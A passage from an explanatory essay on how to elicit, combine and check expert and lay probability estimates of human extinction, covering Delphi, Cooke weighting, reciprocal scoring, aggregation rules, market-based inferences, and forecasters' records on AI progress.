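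She then splits extinction into causes, giving 0.05% each to natural disasters and nuclear war, 0.3% to engineered diseases, 0.5% to AI and 0.1% to anything else. The total is 1%, twice her previous estimate. Listing the causes made her think of AI, which she had not considered before, but listing causes also tends to inflate the total.

In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) consider a different way to find forgotten causes. The assessor imagines a complete extinction scenario, judges how typical it is of all possible futures, and repeats this until no new scenarios come to mind.

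When Ruth revises, she notices that her total of 1% means 10 red balls in 1,000, which she had called clearly more likely than extinction. She made that comparison before she thought of AI, which explains part of the conflict. But 10 balls still seems slightly too many, and she suspects that she chose 0.3% and 0.1% mainly because they looked small. She halves both figures, which brings the total to 0.8%.

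Finally, she records her figure for each cause, her reasons, and what would change her mind. If she later changes her view of AI, she can update the figure for AI and recalculate. Beard and colleagues found that researchers who publish estimates often leave out their reasoning and their uncertainty, mainly to protect their reputations. Admitting uncertainty can make a person seem less credible, and showing the reasoning lets others find mistakes in it.

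Whether the procedure raised or lowered Ruth's estimate depends on which of her first answers we compare it with. Her final figure is about a sixth of her first percentage but 16 times her first answer in the form "1 in X". A researcher who asked her only for percentages would conclude that careful thought made her less worried, and one who asked only for odds would conclude the opposite.

### Working with an interviewer

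Ruth worked alone, but elicitation commonly involves two people. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes them as an expert, who knows the subject, and an analyst, who knows how to turn that knowledge into probabilities.

An interviewer can get answers from people who would otherwise refuse. Beard and colleagues recount how David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They tended to dispute that this could happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic and asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be. He then had the specialists work out what properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, now arguing that public health measures would always be enough to stop it.

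Manheim's questions produced reasons that other people could examine, but imagining the catastrophe may also have pushed the specialists' estimates up.

Training may help too. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours of practice can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, and that one hour of training in probability noticeably improves forecasts. Few people who publish estimates of existential risk report having had such training.

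### Four ways to combine a group's judgement

Groups can use several established procedures, which differ mainly in how much the members influence one another.

| Procedure | What members learn from one another | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous numbers and reasons, over several rounds | A summary of the last round |
| IDEA | Open discussion between two private estimates | An average of the second estimates |
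| Sheffield | Open discussion led by a facilitator | One judgement that the group agrees on |
| Cooke | Usually nothing | An average weighted by performance on test questions |

The research organisation RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, and Saeri and colleagues used it for their study of AI risks. Panel members whose answers are far from the rest have to justify them, which can reveal information that the others lack. Justifying an unusual opinion also takes effort, so some people may move towards the group to avoid it.

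Delphi doesn't always produce agreement. Rowe and Beard describe a study of hepatitis C in which the experts' answers stayed so far apart that the researchers could not establish precise probabilities. This looked like a failure in public health, but Rowe and Beard think such a result would be more useful in the study of existential risk, where people often overstate their confidence.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate". Members argue openly about their differences but don't have to settle them, because each gives a final estimate in private. Some evidence that discussion helps comes from the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, five university teams competed to find the best ways of eliciting and combining beliefs. One of them, the Good Judgment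 Project, found that working in teams, training and keeping score all improved forecasts. However, it did not test IDEA itself, and the answers to its questions became known quickly.

In the Sheffield framework, experts first write down their own judgements, and a facilitator then leads a discussion of the differences. The group then agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing everyone, so members can accept the answer without giving up their own opinions. But a persuasive member or a careless facilitator can distort the answer, and agreeing on one answer can hide how much the members still disagree.

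Good evidence on the accuracy of such methods is hard to collect. Mikkola and colleagues explain that a realistic test needs senior experts to carry out complex tasks with unfamiliar tools, possibly for weeks or months. Experts also differ so much that a conclusive test would need many of them.

Roger Cooke's method has more direct evidence behind it. Experts answer test questions whose answers the researcher knows or can soon find out. For each question, they give a range that should contain the truth a set share of the time, such as 90%. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. Beard and colleagues report that multiple studies have found this weighting more accurate than a simple average.

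### When no test question resembles extinction

Cooke's method depends on the test questions resembling the real one. To estimate extinction risk, a researcher could test AI experts on forecasts of next year's technical milestones, but nobody knows how accuracy on those relates to accuracy on forecasts for 2100. Beard and colleagues note that even superforecasters did much worse on questions about events more than 12 months ahead.

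When experts are weighted by their performance on a test, the choice of test can determine the combined estimate. Suppose one expert puts extinction at 0.1% and another at 10%. If the first does well on the test and gets 90% of the weight, the combined estimate is about 1.1%. If a different test gives the second expert 90% of the weight, it is about 9%. Equal weights would give about 5%, without implying that anyone had measured which expert was more reliable.

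Ordinary tests are also of little use for judging estimates of very small probabilities. The usual scoring rule, the Brier score, makes this worse because it squares errors. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 1.96 and one who gave it 0.001% scores 1.99996, where 2 is the worst possible score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend using the logarithm of the probability, which gives −4.6 and −11.5. This separates the two forecasters clearly, but only if the event happens.

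Researchers have tried other ways to weight experts. Bamber and Aspinall asked experts about rising sea levels twice, two years apart, to see whose answers were stable. But a changed answer can mean that the expert was guessing or that they had learned something. Peer ratings avoid the need for test questions, but Beard and colleagues think they often mean little. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review signs of forecasting skill, including people's behaviour and how well they predict others' forecasts, for cases where the questions won't resolve for years.

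### How the methods compare

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards. They rated ten methods for producing such claims on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy. Almost half of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
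|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted experts, including Cooke's method | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Improved elicitation, including Delphi and IDEA | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

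No method did well on every criterion. Large models scored best on all of them except accessibility, but they need something to model, such as asteroid orbits or the climate. Beard and colleagues recommended wider use of Delphi and similar techniques, especially for AI.

These ratings are informal judgements, and they can change. In their 2018 working paper, Rowe and Beard rated both Cooke's method and Delphi high for rigour, whereas the published review rated weighted methods low to medium. In his reply to the review, Baum agreed that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility. He argued that better analyses would need large investments and that researchers should design them to support decisions.

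### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward careful forecasts that can't be checked in time. Organisers divide forecasters into separate groups and pay them for predicting the other group's median answer. If forecasters expect the other group to aim for the truth, the best way to predict its median is to aim for the truth too. The Forecasting Research Institute used a version of this method in its tournament.

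That expectation is essential, as *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) shows with an example. Anna, Bob and Charlie each predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all do serious research and write 500 million. Once they have settled on one of these answers, nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always do the research, and expect research to lead everyone to the same figure, they have to do the research too in order to win.

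Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 online participants. They asked the participants ten questions about topics such as the weather, share prices and COVID-19, all of which resolved within a month. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, a second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a random draw for the same prizes.

On the main measure, the group that tried to match the superforecasters did about as well as the group that competed on accuracy. Their median error scores (lower is better) were −0.52 and −0.53, compared with −0.34 for the random-draw group. On a second measure, which also counted how well people judged their uncertainty, the accuracy group did slightly better. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that scoring people's predictions of others' forecasts identifies skilled forecasters almost as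 well as scoring their predictions of outcomes.

These results show that the incentive can make people work harder on questions whose answers can be checked, but not that it works for extinction, where the panel people are trying to match may be wrong.

The mathematics in the 2021 paper also shows how the incentive could distort an estimate. Let t be a forecaster's best estimate of the truth and c the average she expects from the others. If α measures how much she cares about being right and π is the size of the prize for matching, her best answer is

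(α × t + π × c) / (α + π).

In the model, a forecaster's own estimate (t) equals the average she expects from the others (c), because forecasters expect other people's information to resemble their own. After months of debate, they may know that it doesn't. Suppose Ruth believes 0.8% but expects the others to average 3%. The larger the prize, the further her best answer moves from her own belief toward 3%. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, she should answer 1.9%, and if the prize matters three times as much, about 2.5%.

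Karger and colleagues propose safeguards, including anonymous teams, forecasters with strong records, and groups large enough to share unusual information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it has reason to use it. These safeguards do less to prevent errors that everyone shares. In the 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that teams may agree because they share misconceptions. They recommend combining the method with short-term questions whose answers can be verified and with checks that people's forecasts are logically consistent.

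### A prediction about colleagues that became a probability

Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misreport. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute presented descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to its LEAP panel. It asked members what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, say each one best matched reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first misreported as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

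*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the question asked what share of the panel would choose a scenario, not how probable the scenario was. A respondent who is barely confident that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as one who is almost certain of it. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

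The two quantities can be far apart. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share she expects is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%,

more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress. If some respondents misread the question and gave their own probability instead, the average mixes the two, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

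The institute had a sensible reason for asking this way. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The institute could have kept that advantage and avoided the confusion by also asking each expert for their own probability.

### How averaging changes the headline

Even when everyone understands the question, the final figure depends on how a researcher combines the answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is about 12% and the median is 1%. The geometric mean of the odds, found by averaging the experts' log-odds and converting the result back to a probability, is also about 1%.

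In a world of 8 billion people, the mean implies almost a billion expected deaths and the other two imply about 80 million. The rules also differ in how the result changes when one expert changes their mind.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to 1 in 100 million | 12.2% | 1% | 0.16% |
| Middle answer rises from 1% to 10% | 14.0% | 10% | 1.6% |
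| Highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 1.6% |

The mean and the median have the same weaknesses here as in the surveys of the public. The geometric mean of odds has a different weakness, because it gives the most confident optimist great influence and falls to zero if even one expert answers exactly zero.

The right way to combine the estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If each of the five is equally likely to have the correct model of the world, the overall probability is the mean of their estimates, because there is a one-in-five chance that the 50% estimate is the one to use. If they all have much the same information and make random errors in judging its strength, averaging their log-odds makes more sense, since errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Real disagreements about extinction probably have both causes. Researchers who report a single figure should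 therefore say which rule they used, and should choose it before seeing the result.

### Estimates drawn from prices

Prediction markets offer a way to infer probabilities without asking anyone for a number. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price reflects how likely traders think it is. But nobody would be alive to collect on a contract that pays out if humanity goes extinct. The forecasting site Metaculus, which rewards accurate users with points, asks people to answer its extinction question in good faith. Rowe and Beard report that in February 2018 the median answer from 96 participants was a 1% chance of extinction by 2100.

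Beard and colleagues discuss two ways around the problem. A market could trade in something that would be useful after a catastrophe, such as places in survival shelters, although those would be worthless if everyone died. Or it could take bets on near misses, such as a large asteroid passing inside the moon's orbit. Traders could collect on those, but someone would still have to estimate how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe. Prices for distant events also tend to be biased, even in markets that predict near-term events well.

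The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish look instead at real interest rates, the return on lending after inflation. People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer more to attract their money. A simple version of the standard economic model gives

r = ρ + δ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's ordinary impatience and δ is the yearly probability of extinction. The last term is the expected growth in consumption, g, multiplied by γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer.

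In this model, a 2% yearly chance of extinction raises the interest rate by about two percentage points. Very beneficial AI would raise it too, since people who expect to be much richer also have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore took low long-term rates as evidence that markets did not expect AI to transform the world soon, for better or worse. Because either prospect would raise rates, a high rate could not show whether investors expected extinction or much greater wealth.

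The method can detect only large and fairly immediate risks. Ruth's 0.8% by 2100 is about 0.01% a year if the risk is constant, and would raise interest rates by about 0.01 percentage points. Even the 25% that the median concerned participant gave at the start of the 2023 debate would add only about 0.4 points. The effects of government borrowing, central bank policy and an ageing population could easily hide a change of that size.

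Another objection is that investors have little to gain from being right. Someone who correctly bets on extinction can't spend the winnings. They can profit only if other investors become worried first, or if they borrow money and spend it beforehand. Lenders limit how much anyone can borrow. A worried minority may therefore be too small to move the price, even if its members act on their beliefs.

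The model also assumes that investors have considered the risk and plan their saving around it. The surveys give reason to doubt this, since people who put the chance of extinction at 5% don't seem to live as if they believed it. If most investors have never thought about extinction, a low interest rate reflects their unexamined estimate.

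## Whether the considered answer is more accurate

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so researchers have to judge the accuracy of considered answers indirectly. They can check whether people change their minds in a consistent way, and whether the people who are best at forecasting other events give higher or lower estimates of the risk.

### The rule on expected changes

Suppose a woman puts the chance of human extinction this century at 5% and is about to spend a month studying the subject. She thinks there is a 30% chance that her estimate will rise to 12% and a 70% chance that it will fall to 2%. In 1,000 cases like hers, the estimate would rise to 12% in about 300, and humanity would die out in 36 of those. It would fall to 2% in the other 700, and humanity would die out in 14 of those. That makes 50 extinctions in 1,000 cases, which is the 5% she started with.

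This match is a requirement of consistency. If she could end up with the estimates p₁, p₂ and so on, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and would trust each of them, then her estimate today should be

p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

A person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Suppose she has a 70% chance of ending at 12% and a 30% chance of ending at 2%. The average is 9%, so her estimate should already be 9%. If she acted on 5% for an ordinary event, she would be willing to sell a bet for $5 today that pays $100 if the event happens, while expecting to buy it back for $9.

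So anyone who expects careful thought to raise their estimate of extinction risk should raise it now, unless they expect it to mislead them. If the woman suspects that half of the four-point rise would come from picturing the catastrophe vividly, she should move to 7% now and treat 9% as too high if she later reaches it.

The rule applies to the average, so a person can still know which way their estimate will probably move. Lewis (2023) gives an example in *Rational predictions often update predictably* of someone who thinks Emmanuel Macron has a 60% chance of winning an election. The next piece of news will probably favour Macron and raise the estimate to 63%, but bad news would be more surprising and might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average of the possible new estimates is still 60%.

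Deadlines also make changes in an estimate predictable. If the risk of extinction by 2100 is 5% and the yearly risk is constant, each safe year lowers the remaining risk by about 0.07 percentage points. The small chance of a catastrophe, which would raise the estimate to 100%, balances these small falls. If the catastrophe came without warning, anyone checking the estimate beforehand would only have seen it fall.

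### People who have not finished thinking

People can change their estimates through thought alone because they have not worked out most of what their beliefs imply. An ideal reasoner, who already knew every implication, would never do so. Someone might say the risk is 5% while accepting a series of premises whose probabilities multiply to 1%. They may lower their estimate when they do the multiplication, even though they have learned nothing new about the world.

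A person can still use a rough version of the rule by treating the result of their own calculation as unknown. The students who had five seconds to multiply the numbers from 1 to 8 guessed far too low. A student who knew that people usually guess too low could have raised their guess without finishing the multiplication.

For extinction, though, whether estimates rise or fall depends on the method. Listing causes tends to raise them, multiplying steps often lowers them, and asking the college graduates for odds with a list of rare events lowered their median estimate by a factor of 750,000. Someone who doesn't yet know which method they will use therefore has little reason to adjust their estimate in advance.

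A researcher can sometimes predict a change in an estimate that the person giving it can't. Anyone who had seen the graduates' results could guess that the next person to write 5% would give a much smaller estimate if asked for it as "1 in X". That person didn't knowingly break the rule, but their 5% clearly wasn't an average over everything they might come to think. An unexamined estimate is even less likely to be such an average.

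### How much an estimate should move

*You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that a rational person could revise their estimate of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point most weeks, though it advises against trying to do so.

Learning can account for only a limited amount of this movement. A person who follows the rule can't use earlier changes to predict how far, or in which direction, their estimate will move next on average, because they would already have made that correction. The squares of all their changes therefore add up, on average, to the squared distance between their first and last estimates. For someone who starts at probability p and eventually learns the answer, finishing at 0% or 100%, this total averages p(1 − p).

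Starting from 5%, the total is 0.0475. Each one-point change uses up 0.0001, so it would take about 475 such changes, or nine years of weekly ones, to exhaust the total. A nine-point swing uses up 0.0081, so about six swings would exhaust it. Carlsmith said his estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had in mind. If that happened more than a few times, much of the movement was probably noise, and the average of his answers on several days would be a better guide to his view than any single answer.

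### Short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament

Consistent estimates can still be wrong. Better evidence of accuracy comes from the 2022 persuasion tournament, in which 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly level with the bottom 3%.

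Both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
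| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But faster progress in AI generally would produce all four, so they are not separate tests. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, which would count heavily against their forecasts. If a single surprise explains all four, that chance could be as high as 2.3%.

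The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only about AI.

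People who did well on the short-term questions gave about the same estimates of long-term risks as people who did poorly. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This result doesn't show which side is right about extinction. With only 38 questions, luck could hide a real connection between forecasting skill and views on risk. The result also doesn't support a compromise between the two sides, since both could be wrong in the same direction.

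### Predicting what other people think

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risks. In tests with known answers, people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to predict events well, so this is some evidence for the sceptics' lower estimates.

However, people can do well on this measure just by holding a common opinion. Suppose that 70 out of 100 forecasters put a risk at 0.5% and 30 put it at 10%, and that everyone assumes most people agree with them. The 70 will predict the group's median exactly, while the 30 will miss it by a factor of 20. These results would be the same whether the true risk were 0.01% or 50%.

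The 38 answered questions also weaken the case. If good judgement led people to give low estimates, the most accurate forecasters on those questions should have given lower estimates than the others, but they didn't. The short-term record is a noisy measure of judgement, but unlike the other measure, it compares people's forecasts with what happened and not just with each other's.

### Skills that improve ordinary forecasts

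A considered answer might still be better because of how people reach it. The Good Judgment Project found that training, teamwork and keeping score all improve forecasts of geopolitical events. In geopolitical forecasting tournaments, people who revised often and in small steps tended to be more accurate than those who made rare, large changes. This evidence is weaker because forecasters choose how often to revise, and careful people may simply follow the news more closely.

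It is uncertain whether these habits help with forecasts about distant dates. *Is it so much to ask*, an essay on the lack of reliable forecasts of existential risk, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters. People learn which habits work by seeing how their forecasts scored, and no forecast about 2100 has been scored yet.

Accuracy is also hard to test when probabilities are very small. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change. The algorithm did well on the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Applied to extinction, it would give a probability of zero every year and be right until extinction happened. A good score on such questions therefore can't show whether someone would notice a catastrophe coming. Taking the median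 of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but this can't correct an error that most of them share.

Data on past events may not help enough either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Attacks become rarer in a regular pattern as the number of deaths rises. Extending that pattern to eight billion deaths gives about a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. But the data cover only a small part of the range from one death to eight billion, and more practice at forecasting elections would not fill that gap. If the pattern changes slightly for attacks larger than any so far, the chance could be 1,000 times lower, and new weapons could make it higher.

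Training might still help people avoid contradictions and understand what their probability estimates mean. Experiments on small risks with known probabilities could show which forms of training do that, even if they can't show the correct probability of extinction.

### The same question nine months apart

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) offers a rare look at how considered views change over time. The institute's panel of AI experts answered the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They divided their probability among levels of AI's impact by 2040, using a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable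 to the rise of humans.

| Group, same people both times | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026.

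Although the average forecast rose, many individual forecasts fell. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by that much, and 74% stayed within one level. If random changes were equally common in both directions, they could account for most of these large movements. The average rise would then come from a modest shift across the group and from large increases being slightly more common than large decreases.

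The survey can't separate the effect of new evidence from that of further thought. AI improved a great deal between the two waves, and the panellists had nine more months to think, during which many answered detailed questions about AI for other surveys. The public's answers barely changed, but the public is a poor control group because it may have both followed the news less and thought less about the question.

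A better design would be to tell some panellists to reflect and survey them again after a week, and to survey others again after nine months. A week leaves little time for news, so any change in the first group would come mostly from thought or noise. It would also help to ask everyone which event or argument had changed their mind, though people don't always know.

We would learn little about extinction even from a clear answer, because the scale measures impact, whether good or bad. A person could move AI from level 8 to level 9 because they expect it to cure most diseases.

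### Whether study corrects inflated estimates

One reading is that gut estimates start too high and fall when the risk can be studied well. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* argues that when people first hear about one of the most plausible threats to humanity, they might reasonably give a 10% chance that it is a major danger. If they could then study it until the answer was clear, they should expect a 90% chance of becoming less worried. Getting a clear answer is easier for climate change, which has tested models and historical data, than for AI, where arguments rely on vague concepts and loose analogies. Estimates for AI therefore stay near 10% while estimates for other threats fall.

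The essay presents this as rational. Suppose there are ten threats, each with a 10% chance of being serious, and researchers can settle only five of them. The chance that all five turn out to be harmless is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In that case, the other five would stay at 10% each and look like the greatest dangers, mainly because nobody could study them. Most of them would probably prove harmless too, but 10% would be the right estimate for each until someone could find out which ones were dangerous.

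A reader of the essay objected that 10% is too high a starting point. Many ideas prompt the thought "maybe that could kill everyone", and the reader expected to lower the estimate to about 1% in 99 cases out of 100. Even if the remaining case turned out to be certain doom, the rule on expected changes would give

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%.

The essay's author replied that the 10% applied only to the most plausible threats, and that the estimate for a threat like the collapse of honeybee populations should start below 1%. Another reader thought that building AI more powerful than humans is dangerous enough on its face to justify starting near 50%. Because there is so little evidence to change people's estimates, the differences in where they start may explain much of their later disagreement.

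In a different version of the argument, the starting estimates are mistaken. titotal describes a man who knows nothing about the Yellowstone supervolcano and, to avoid sounding overconfident, gives a 5% chance that it will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is too high by a factor of about 700. titotal calls this "humility bias", and on this account it also inflates estimates that nobody can check. A well-known thinker's guess of 5% can also come to look like an expert consensus if others repeat it.

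Some evidence suggests that considered estimates of existential risk are more accurate than unexamined ones. Ord's *The Precipice* ranks engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers above nuclear war and climate change, and describes the case for risk from AI as the most speculative among the major risks. Fears that overpopulation would soon cause an existential catastrophe were respectable in the 1960s and 1970s but have since faded. Humanity's long survival is a good reason to lower a gut estimate of the risk from asteroids or volcanoes.

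But the ranking would look the same if new technologies really were more dangerous than old ones. The essay's example of overpopulation was chosen after that fear had faded, so it can't show how often such fears fade. First answers aren't reliably near 10% either, since the college graduates' median for extinction from AI was 2%, while the Rethink Priorities survey found about 15%. Further study of AI has not always lowered estimates. Carlsmith raised his from 5% to more than 10% within about a year.

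The argument is hard to refute using AI risk alone because it predicts that estimates for hard-to-study risks will barely move. Researchers could test it by listing threats that people once considered plausible but uncertain, choosing them without regard to how they turned out, and then counting how many became more worrying as evidence improved. If many more than one in ten did, a 10% starting estimate would look too low.

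### Whether forecasters keep underestimating AI

The opposite reading is that forecasters anchored on slow change and have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. For example, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters in the tournament expected spending on the largest AI training runs to grow by 6–11% a year and experts expected 6–20%, while the research group Epoch AI estimated 34–91%. Over five years, spending would grow by about 70% at 11% a year and more than quadruple at 34%.

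Surprises have continued since the tournament. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that by August 2026 AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts had given a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven famous mathematics questions known as the Millennium Prize problems. Many of those who gave low forecasts had pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, which looks like anchoring on slow change. But some had also noted that a solution must wait at least two years for the prize, so part of their doubt was about the rules rather than AI.

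The panel's forecasts of AI's ability to do long tasks soon looked too low. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the length at an 80% success rate grew equally fast from May, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of December, about four times the experts' forecast.

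However, forecasters who expected rapid change have a more even record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

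| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software problems solved | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity tasks solved | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks solved | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
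| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on two of the five tests. They badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, and it did. One such miss is unremarkable, since events with a 30% chance should happen 30% of the time. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

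Individual forecasters' records are mixed too. The blog Planned Obsolescence somewhat overestimated AI's test scores in 2025 and greatly underestimated its revenue. By August 2026, it judged that AI was reaching that year's milestones 30–50% faster than it had predicted. AI was far ahead of the forecast in mathematics, but no AI had yet organised a wedding. The blog's author had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

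The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development within a few years. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that in 2025 revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but company valuations and the speed-up of AI research were behind it. By November 2026 the research speed-up seemed to be five months ahead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their forecasts were too fast for 2025 and too slow for 2026, so their errors look less like a constant bias than the errors of forecasters who expected slow change do.

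Lewis shows why it can be a mistake to trust whoever expected rapid progress first. Suppose the consensus gives ten events a 90% chance each, and nine of them happen. Someone who said 99% every time will see the consensus move towards them nine times out of ten. But the one event that didn't happen gives them a worse Brier score than the consensus, 0.196 against 0.180 (lower is better).

Underestimating AI's progress also explains only part of the disagreement about extinction. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the experts' median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was only five times as high if progress was rapid as if it was slow. In 2023, the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times as high as the sceptics'.

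The two readings can therefore both be right, because they concern different parts of the estimate. Forecasters may have underestimated how quickly AI would improve and also overestimated how likely very capable AI is to kill everyone. The surprises so far have mainly been about what AI can do.

Some forecasts of harm from AI can be checked against later events. LEAP asked how likely AI is to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The outcome would test whether AI causes serious accidents, but not whether those accidents could escalate to human extinction.

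The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1.
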